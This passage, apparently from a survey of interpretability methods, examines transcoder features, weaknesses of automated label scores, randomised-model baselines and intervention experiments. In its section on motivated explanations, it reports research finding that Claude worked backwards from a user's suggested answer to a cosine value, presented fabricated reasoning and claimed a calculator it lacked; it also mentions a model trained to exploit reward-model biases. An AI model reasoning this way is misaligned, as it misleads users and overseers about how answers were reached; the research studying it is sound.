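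They are also less likely to reappear when training starts from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as shared if both its directions had a close match in the other transcoder.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between two runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
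| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the middle row, 89% of neuron features reappeared, compared with about 3% of the others. Making the dictionary four times larger added very few shared features. The total levelled off near 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer because each neuron is counted once for each sign.

Part of the reason is that many unmatched features keep much of their random starting direction through training. In the TopK transcoders, the reading direction of a typical unmatched feature had a similarity of 0.48 to its starting direction, compared with nearly zero for neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss faster, and the share of features whose reading direction was fairly close to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%. Two different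 dictionaries can therefore reach the same loss, and which one a researcher ends up labeling depends largely on the starting point.

JumpReLU transcoders are a large exception. At a similar size, a JumpReLU transcoder had 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 features that reappeared in another run, so at least 54,000 of the reappearing features matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features. Their Jacobian results come only from JumpReLU transcoders, while most of their evidence for instability comes from TopK ones. Many of these 54,000 features may be stable patterns in the text that the layer never computes as units, like the "giraffe" feature in the animal drawer, but nobody has tested this yet.

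There are other reasons not to dismiss the unmatched features. Some may lie along a curve or surface that the model uses, which each training run could divide differently. Olah would count that as a failure of simplicity, which makes the model harder to understand, rather than a failure of faithfulness, which makes the explanation false. In an experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing 63 features that closely matched addition neurons reduced accuracy from 94% to 75%. Removing 24 weakly matched features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski take them to be artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 31%, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone.

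A preliminary check on two cross-layer transcoders fits the skipped steps in the toy model. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its reading direction resembled any neuron's, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The features that write more to later layers could be shortcuts, or they could be genuine features that resemble no single neuron because the model spreads them over several layers.

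Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons with rare, specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and picked the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair. The text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 76% of cases, compared with 0% for the chosen neuron. The result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained, since two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B that detected the pairs about equally well scored 22% and 3%.

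Eight neurons together detected a pair almost as well as eight features did, so the neurons still carry the information. A label such as "social security" therefore accurately describes something the layer contains. It is much weaker evidence that the layer handles the phrase as one unit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the model really represents features like these.

In their example, three neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B are active when it translates the Russian word for "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A transcoder trained on that layer has two features whose most strongly activating excerpts contain only "red", and each feature's writing direction is close to a mixture of four neurons. "Red" describes these features better than any short label would describe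 the neurons. But someone who read only the label would not learn that the layer produces "red" with neurons it also uses for "transparent" and "teddy".

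## Do label scores separate true labels from convenient ones?

The label "red" would probably score well on an automated test, because it fits the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. Such a test is useful only if a true label scores higher than a convenient one, which reads well and fits those texts but misdescribes the feature.

### Scoring a label with a judge

Suppose a feature fires only on discussions of chess openings. To test a label for it, a researcher collects 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random texts on which it doesn't. A second language model, the judge, reads the label and decides whether the feature should fire on each of the 100 texts. The label's score is the share of decisions the judge gets right.

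With the label "chess openings", the judge accepts 46 of the 50 activating texts, missing four that name an opening without mentioning chess. It rejects all 50 random texts, so the label scores 96%. With the label "games and sports", the judge accepts all 50 activating texts and wrongly accepts two random ones about football, so the worse label scores higher, at 98%.

If the judge accepts a share *r* of the activating texts and wrongly accepts a share *q* of the others, the score is

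$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{r+(1-q)}{2}$$

When the other texts are random, *q* is roughly the share of all text that the label fits. "Games and sports" might fit 2% of ordinary text, which lowers its score by one percentage point. The label's breadth matters much more outside the test. Paulo and colleagues note that a feature typically fires on less than 0.01% of excerpts. If this one fires on 1 text in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary texts will include about 200 on games and sports, and the feature will fire on only one of them, so anyone using the label to predict when it fires would be wrong on the other 199.

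Paulo and colleagues call this method detection. They also use a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the label describes those words. A label that names the right words but misses the context can still do well at fuzzing, which is one reason they recommend using more than one score. To compare the scores with human opinion, they had people rate how well 81 labels fitted excerpts of text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, and detection scores 0.59. But the four possible ratings didn't include one for a label that fits but is too broad, so this agreement doesn't show that the scores penalise such labels.

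### Hard negatives

The result changes if the 50 other texts are hard negatives, meaning texts that resemble the activating ones. For the chess feature, they might be about chess endgames, draughts and football. With the label "chess openings", the judge now wrongly accepts five texts that mention an opening in passing, while with "games and sports" it accepts all 50.

| Label | Score with random texts | Score with similar texts |
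|---|---|---|
| "chess openings" | (46 + 50) / 100 = 96% | (46 + 45) / 100 = 91% |
| "games and sports" | (50 + 48) / 100 = 98% | (50 + 0) / 100 = 50% |

The broad label does no better than guessing, while the true one loses five points.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a general check for this weakness. The check takes a concept that correctly describes a neuron and makes it too generic by also applying it to random inputs where it doesn't belong. A good scoring method should give the generic version a lower score. A companion check makes the concept too narrow. Most of the scoring methods examined in the paper failed at least one of the two checks.

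Random texts are especially unlikely to expose a label that is only moderately too broad. If a feature fires on 1 text in 10,000 and its label fits 2 in 10,000, the label is wrong about half the texts it fits, but a sample of 50 random texts will almost never include an error. The exceptions that absorption creates are hard to find this way for the same reason.

Someone still has to choose the hard negatives or have an agent search for them. Paulo and colleagues accept that the choice of non-activating texts needs more work. One option is to use texts on which the feature is off but another feature with a similar writing direction is on. This would prevent anyone with a favourite label from choosing the texts. But the test would then depend on the other features in the dictionary, so the same label could score differently in a larger dictionary.

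*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated texts that were meant to activate them. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but fired on none of their new texts. For three of the eight, the texts may be at fault, because they began with the words that should have activated the feature. Other features fired reliably on new texts and looked interpretable to a person, but their labels scored 0.6 or less. A low score can therefore mean that the labeller labelled a clear feature badly.

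Researchers also use label scores to compare methods. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features scored higher than SAE features at both detection and fuzzing, with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature. The transcoder labels were also more accurate on texts where the features fired weakly. This is good evidence that short labels cover more of what a transcoder feature responds to, but much weaker evidence that the labels are narrow enough.

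### One label for many features

Even a label that fits its feature well may fit many others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

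McCann also measured how much a label narrows down which feature it refers to. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits amount to a choice among about seven features.

These labels may still be true. Features in different layers may carry the same information forward, as McCann acknowledges, and then they should share a label. But the experts' notes show that some of the features called "plural nouns" differed in ways the label left out. One note mentions algebra, another scientific writing, and others mention several languages or particular verb forms that the feature predicts. If someone reports that a model used its "plural nouns" feature, a reader can't tell from the label which of these features it was.

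The figures may not hold for whole dictionaries. Nearly all the most common labels concern grammatical number, gender or verb agreement, so the study probably concentrated on such features. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more than the experts' labels, but hasn't measured this.

Detection scores one feature at a time, so it can't reveal the problem. If two features have the same label and fire on the same test texts, they must get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. McCann proposes testing each feature against its closest neighbours. The judge would see two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and would use the label to decide which is more likely to activate the feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge should be right about half the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs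 of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score. McCann describes the procedure but doesn't try it on a dictionary.

Dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the label would take less compute. But it would reduce the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101 even where that is the best short description available, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word. The comparison with neighbours is harder to evade because only differences that help the judge raise the score.

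### A high score without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether simple rules could do well at fuzzing without using the label. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, labels and scores. In texts where a feature was active, Neuronpedia's software marked only the words whose activation was at least 30% of the highest in that text, an average of 1.9 marks for GPT-2 features. In the other texts, it marked as many words as were active at any strength in a typical activating text, an average of 3.6. The number of marks was therefore a strong clue to the right answer.

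A rule that only counted marks, and was given how many marks the non-activating texts carried, had an accuracy of 96.9%, averaged over activating and non-activating texts. The language models that had judged the same items, given the labels, scored 83.8%. Having the number makes the rule's task easier, so Chen also tried a rule that had to infer the number from the marks. On 500 new GPT-2 features, this rule scored 90.2% and the language models scored 84.4%. The result for a small set of Gemma features was inconclusive.

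The two judging models don't seem to have used the clue. Neither followed the number of marks, and when Chen retested one without the clue, its scores stayed about the same. Chen therefore doesn't conclude that published rankings of features are wrong. But an absolute score of 84% is hard to interpret as evidence for the label when a rule that ignores the label can get 90%.

The labels did contain real information. Chen cut test texts at random points, which removed clues about where a feature was likely to fire, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations from each label. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When Chen gave each feature another feature's label, the correlation fell to 0.013. Swapping labels is an easy control and should accompany every reported score, but it can establish only that a label is better than an irrelevant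 one, a test that "Games and sports" would easily pass.

### Features from a model that has learned nothing

Another check is to label features from a model with random weights. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023, in one of the first large SAE studies. They randomised their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, such as "file", but could not sensibly interpret the rest. Another group randomised Pythia-70M and got similar results. Their most interesting features responded to one token each, such as "man", and most of the others fired on more than a tenth of all tokens with no obvious pattern.

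Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Their paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four altered versions:

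- In one, random values replaced all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.
- Another had the same random weights but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output.
- A third used the weights the model had before any training.
- The control kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of every input token, so the same word never looked the same twice.

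For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features and then judged them by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in most layers. The control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively poorly, which fits the earlier results on small models. The randomised versions' reconstruction measures, such as explained variance, were closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

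Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring method explains part of this. Features that respond to one token are the easiest to label and judge, and a random network has many of them. Every occurrence of "tasks" enters the network as the same vector, and random weights transform that vector without necessarily mixing it with others. An SAE can therefore still find a direction for "tasks" many layers later. A label that names the word will be true and score well, although the network has learned nothing about tasks.

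Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't grow this way. The randomised features also had worse labels the more tokens they responded to, while some trained features responded to many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. The average score doesn't show this difference because it counts a feature for the word "tasks" and a feature for a more abstract idea equally. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features are much rarer in a randomised GPT-2, which also suggests that trained models contain something these averages don't capture.

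The labels deserve more suspicion than the reply suggests. One feature from a randomised model was active on "Stark" in all three excerpts that Heap and colleagues print, which mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama labelled it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A feature that responded to "small" was labelled as adjectives describing size, or nouns for things whose size someone is describing. Other excerpts might have justified a wider label, but in both cases the labeller seems to have given a general theme instead of the obvious word. A judge could still do fairly well with such a label, since "Stark" looks more like an owner's name than a randomly marked word does.

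Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average label score is not enough to show that SAEs capture something special about trained models. They don't claim that SAEs fail to do so. They also allow that an SAE might accurately describe a random network, whose only computation is to preserve patterns in its input. The experiment therefore shows that a label can be true of a model's activations without describing anything the model has learned, but it doesn't show that high-scoring labels are false.

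### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed how poorly SAEs can recover known features, also tested SAEs on real language models. They left the language model alone and restricted what the SAE could learn. Each of their three baselines started with random directions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random writing directions throughout training. The encoder can learn freely.
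- The frozen encoder keeps its random reading directions. Only the thresholds for firing and the writing directions can change.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its writing directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Its encoder can also learn freely.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and compared them on four measures: explained variance, label scores, probing and causal editing. For label scores, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features of each kind and then scored each label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not, as in the chess example. Probing measured how well the single best feature could detect a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some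 of a model's feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The headline results look bad for SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85. But no single baseline achieved all of these figures. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, while those for causal editing and explained variance come from the soft-frozen one. The full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are more mixed:

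| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The baselines with completely fixed directions explain much less variance and do clearly worse at causal editing. The causal editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. Measured against 0.5, the drop in causal editing is larger than it looks, and the frozen decoder achieved very little. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so matching them there is weak evidence that a baseline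 edits well.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If the direction a feature ought to have is at right angles to its random start, the feature can still reach a similarity of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a similarity of 0.6 as a match in some of their comparisons with neurons, so a soft-frozen feature could have learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. Most of the performance on these two tests evidently doesn't require an SAE to find particular writing directions.

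They also offer a reason why good probing scores are so easy to get. Their Gemma dictionaries have about 74,000 features, so some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

Across the models and designs tested, fully trained SAEs did beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

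### What a label score leaves out

The label scores match closely because they depend on which texts a feature fires on, not on what it writes. The clearest evidence comes from an audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin (2026) took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its writing directions, so that each feature fired on the same texts as before but wrote something unrelated. The average label score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle, while the score for causal editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

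Label scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Two of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines have encoders that learn freely, so it isn't surprising that features with restricted writing directions can have good labels. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder is the fairer test of label scores, and it did not match the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

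Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, adjusted so that the usual number of features fired at once. Its labels scored 0.694, about 0.10 below those of the trained SAE. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.01, so the gap is real, and label scores can distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones. But because random directions score about 0.69, an average that high doesn't by itself show that features are even moderately interpretable.

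Small differences between good SAEs are harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and checked which of 34 measures distinguished the variants despite variation between training runs. Only seven did, and the label score was not one of them. Four of the seven measure reconstruction. A team that compares two similar designs once and picks the one with the better label score may therefore be choosing by luck. A team that already prefers one design could also repeat the comparison until that design scores higher.

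Other tests in SAEBench have worse problems. In one, a researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, then removes the features most associated with gender to see how much of the bias disappears. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another test measures whether removing features harms the detection of one profession without harming others. In some settings, its scores fell the longer an SAE trained. Probing scores tracked feature quality reasonably well but reached their ceiling too early. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 at detecting a single known feature, although the average similarity between an SAE's features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

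Chanin could not check label scores in this way, because the features in artificial data have no meaning that a label could describe. No one yet knows how closely a dictionary's average label score tracks how well it recovers true features.

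## What interventions can and cannot show about a label

A label score depends on which texts activate a feature, so it can't show what the feature does inside the model. To find that out, a researcher can change the feature while the model runs and compare the result with what the label predicts.

### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the replacement model, features labelled "Dallas" activated features labelled "Texas", which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer.

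To test this account on the original model, the team suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected a group called "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features they labelled "California". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas sentence and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

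This result could have refuted the labels. If the "Texas" features tracked large cities or the American South, we would not expect the swap to produce the capital of California. The swap would also work if the "Texas" features simply promoted the word "Austin" and the "California" features promoted "Sacramento", and this explanation is harder to rule out. But when the team suppressed the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features alone, the model stopped naming a capital, which counts against this explanation.

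Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard because the test doesn't depend on the explanation it is testing. They note one limit, which is that the features belong to the transcoder although the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder misrepresented the model, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear, so the test is still partly independent.

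Some of the effects measured in these experiments are less informative than the model's answer. The edit holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically match the direct effects in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

The swap also doesn't establish that the model reached "Austin" only through Texas, because the diagram contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The label "Texas" is a simplification too, since one feature in that group responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this sentence.

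### When the model's own explanation is motivated

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model itself wrote the motivated explanation. Claude had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly, but it wrote out its reasoning and gave the cosine as 0.8. The true value is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked it with a calculator might not have suspected anything.

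Claude's written reasoning presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer, but the features suggested that Claude had worked backwards to it from the answer in the user's hint. Features for the "4" in the hint and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 fed into features labelled "divide by 5" and "4 / 5 → 0.8", and then into "say 8".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in turn, and the groups that depended on it became less active. Suppressing "4 / 5 → 0.8" or "say 8" made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the response away from 0.8.

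Changing the hint also changed Claude's reasoning, which ended at whatever answer the user suggested. But in a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and kept the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

Changing the hint doesn't involve the features, so it would have shown that Claude depended on the user's answer even if every label were wrong. The features also explain how the hint led to 0.8, and that explanation relies on the suppression experiments. A third example, which had no hint, is less conclusive. Claude claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the diagram showed no sign of a real calculation. But the method misses a great deal, so the model could have done a calculation that the features didn't capture.

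The researchers acknowledge that they had a clear idea of what they would find in these examples. An auditor who didn't already suspect the hint would have a harder task. The experiment also doesn't show why Claude used the hint, because the replacement model copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

An edit can change a model's answer simply by damaging the activation. Let **h** be the original activation, **z** the SAE's feature activations, $D$ the decoder matrix and **b** the decoder's fixed offset. The reconstruction is $\mathbf{b}+D\mathbf{z}$, and the part it misses is

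$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{b}+D\mathbf{z})$$

Suppose a researcher changes the feature activations to **z′** and gives the model the new reconstruction, $\mathbf{b}+D\mathbf{z}'$. The total change to the activation is

$$(\mathbf{b}+D\mathbf{z}')-\mathbf{h}=D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})-\mathbf{e}$$

The researcher wanted only the change $D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})$, but has also removed **e**. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding it back:

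$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{b}+D\mathbf{z}'+\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}+D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z})$$

For example, take an activation of (3, 1) and an SAE with no offset and one active feature, which writes in the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 2.8. The reconstruction is (2.8, 0), and the error is (0.2, 1). Switching the feature off gives (0.2, 1) if the researcher keeps the error and (0, 0) if they drop it. If the model's answer depends only on the second number, it changes only when the error is dropped. The researcher might then attribute the change to the feature, even though the feature never writes to that number.

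Researchers can check for this problem with a null edit, which leaves every feature unchanged. The model runs exactly as before if the reconstruction error is added back, so any change in the output when the error is left out is damage from the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues found that this damage can be large in Pythia-70M.

Keeping the error can also hide part of a feature's role. If the SAE captured only some of the model's information about Texas, the rest stays in **e** when the researcher switches off the "Texas" feature. In the small example, 0.2 of the original 3 remains.

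The corrected edit may still produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own. For example, the Dallas experiment suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, but these features are never negative in an ordinary run. The model's response to such an activation may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

### A successful edit through an unused route

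Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small example in which an edit works perfectly but identifies the wrong mechanism. A network takes a number *x* and turns it into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1+2h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

so the network returns *x*. The third unit does all the work. The output ignores the first unit, and the second unit is always 0, although it would affect the output if something activated it.

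The edit in question is activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. To patch along a direction **v**, a researcher changes only the amount of **v** in the activation:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}\big)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches along **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the ignored unit with the silent one. The component along **v** is 1/√2 in the current run and 5/√2 in the source run, so the patch adds 4/√2 times **v**, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

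The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch read the difference between the inputs from a unit that doesn't affect the output and wrote it to a unit that is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an encoder reading in this direction would track the input correctly. Someone could label the direction "the value of the input" and confirm the label both on new inputs and with the patch, without learning which unit the network uses.

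Makelov and colleagues also found this in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then mention one of them again as the person giving something to the other. If John is repeated, the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. An earlier study traced how attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still looked for name position in that MLP, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction until patching along it has the desired effect.

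They measured success by how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removed. Patching along the direction they found removed 46.7%. If the MLP carried the information, patching the whole MLP should have had at least as much effect, but it slightly strengthened the preference.

They then removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The patch's effect fell to 13.5%, though it would have kept working if the remaining part had carried the information. When they tried the same check on a direction in the residual stream, which the information does pass through, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (A figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.) MLPs have many directions that could produce this kind of false result, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions of this one's hidden activations don't affect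 its output.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the toy network, where someone could redescribe the three units so that the suspect direction became the genuine one. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where such a redescription would have to combine separate components of the model.

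Reconstruction gives SAEs some protection in the toy network. The hidden values are always (*x*, 0, *x*), so an SAE that reconstructs them well must have a feature that writes in the direction (1, 0, 1). Changing that feature to match an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5), as the network normally would, and the output changes through the third unit. Real SAEs are less accurate, and researchers often push features far beyond their normal values, so the protection is only partial.

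### How often edits take the wrong route

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of edits that move a model's activations away from their usual values. Some are harmless, while others activate hidden pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. Normally, nobody can tell whether a successful edit used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. To find out whether an edit had relied on them, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the edit still worked.

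One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and another was to choose a singular or plural verb. Some planted pathways made individual neurons unusually active, while others kept every neuron within its normal range and made only their combined activity unusual.

Distrusting edits that move an activation far from its usual values was a poor safeguard on the pronoun task. Two standard measures of distance ranked a wrong-route success as more unusual than a genuine one only 21 to 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

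Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while keeping the activity of later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer shrank, the edit had depended on unusual activity. This test ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82 to 100% of the time when the planted pathway involved unusually active neurons. When every neuron stayed in range, it was correct only 39 to 70% of the time in the three larger models. A more elaborate version was correct 73 to 85% of the time in five of those six cases, but was no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

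Distributed alignment search was especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways involved unusually active neurons, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. An optimiser will use whatever changes the answer most easily, so success alone does not show that it has found the model's own mechanism.

In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on the verb task looked suspicious. These results are only partly reassuring, because the same check detected 80 to 94% of wrong-route successes when planted pathways made neurons unusually active, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range.

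The experiment didn't test SAE features. These features are learned by reconstruction, without a search for directions that change an answer, so they are probably less exposed to this problem. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one with the best effect is also searching.

### When backup routes hide a used feature

Switching off a feature may have no effect even though the model uses it. Suppose a feature adds *a* to the score of the correct answer, where *a* is normally 3, and a backup adds ReLU(3 − *a*). In an ordinary run, the feature adds 3 and the backup adds 0. If a researcher switches the feature off, it adds 0 and the backup adds 3. The answer's score doesn't change, so the researcher might reject a correct label.

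Language models contain backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one component during factual recall, later components made up for some of the loss. An earlier study of GPT-2 small found similar "backup heads". Ranking components by how much removing them changes the output can therefore misrepresent how the intact model works.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of a model compensates when an attention head is removed. For each head in Pythia-1B, the researchers used the 2% of 1 million tokens where the head's direct contribution to the output was largest. They compared the loss of that contribution with the change in the final output, and any difference was due to the rest of the model compensating. The model partly compensated for many heads in later layers, and the same was true across model sizes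 and families. Removing a head still usually caused a small but noticeable change in the output.

These studies concern attention heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features have backups of the same kind. But an SAE can create a similar problem by itself if it splits a concept across several features. Switching one off may then have little effect because the others still carry the concept. Researchers can switch off the whole group, or hold later layers at their original values and measure only the feature's direct contribution.

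A large effect can also make a feature seem more important than it is. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to match the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and most of the support came from elsewhere, including features for herbs and aromatics. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". When an answer wins by a small margin, removing a minor contributor can change it.

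### Predicting effects from the weights

Liu and Deng avoid some of the labeller's influence by predicting what a feature will do before looking at any text. They multiply the direction a feature writes by the model's output weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means the feature should make that token more likely. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has high scores for "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

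A feature counted as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and had similar stored vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 24 to 26% of features met these criteria, averaged over the layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last.

These percentages depend on where Liu and Deng set the thresholds, which they based on the median feature in one layer. A looser setting raised the share for Gemma 2 9B to about 50%, and a stricter one lowered it to 10%. A feature can also pass without meaning much. One that passed has "Ex", "EX" and "exh" among its top tokens, which have little in common except their spelling. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how many features lack a meaning.

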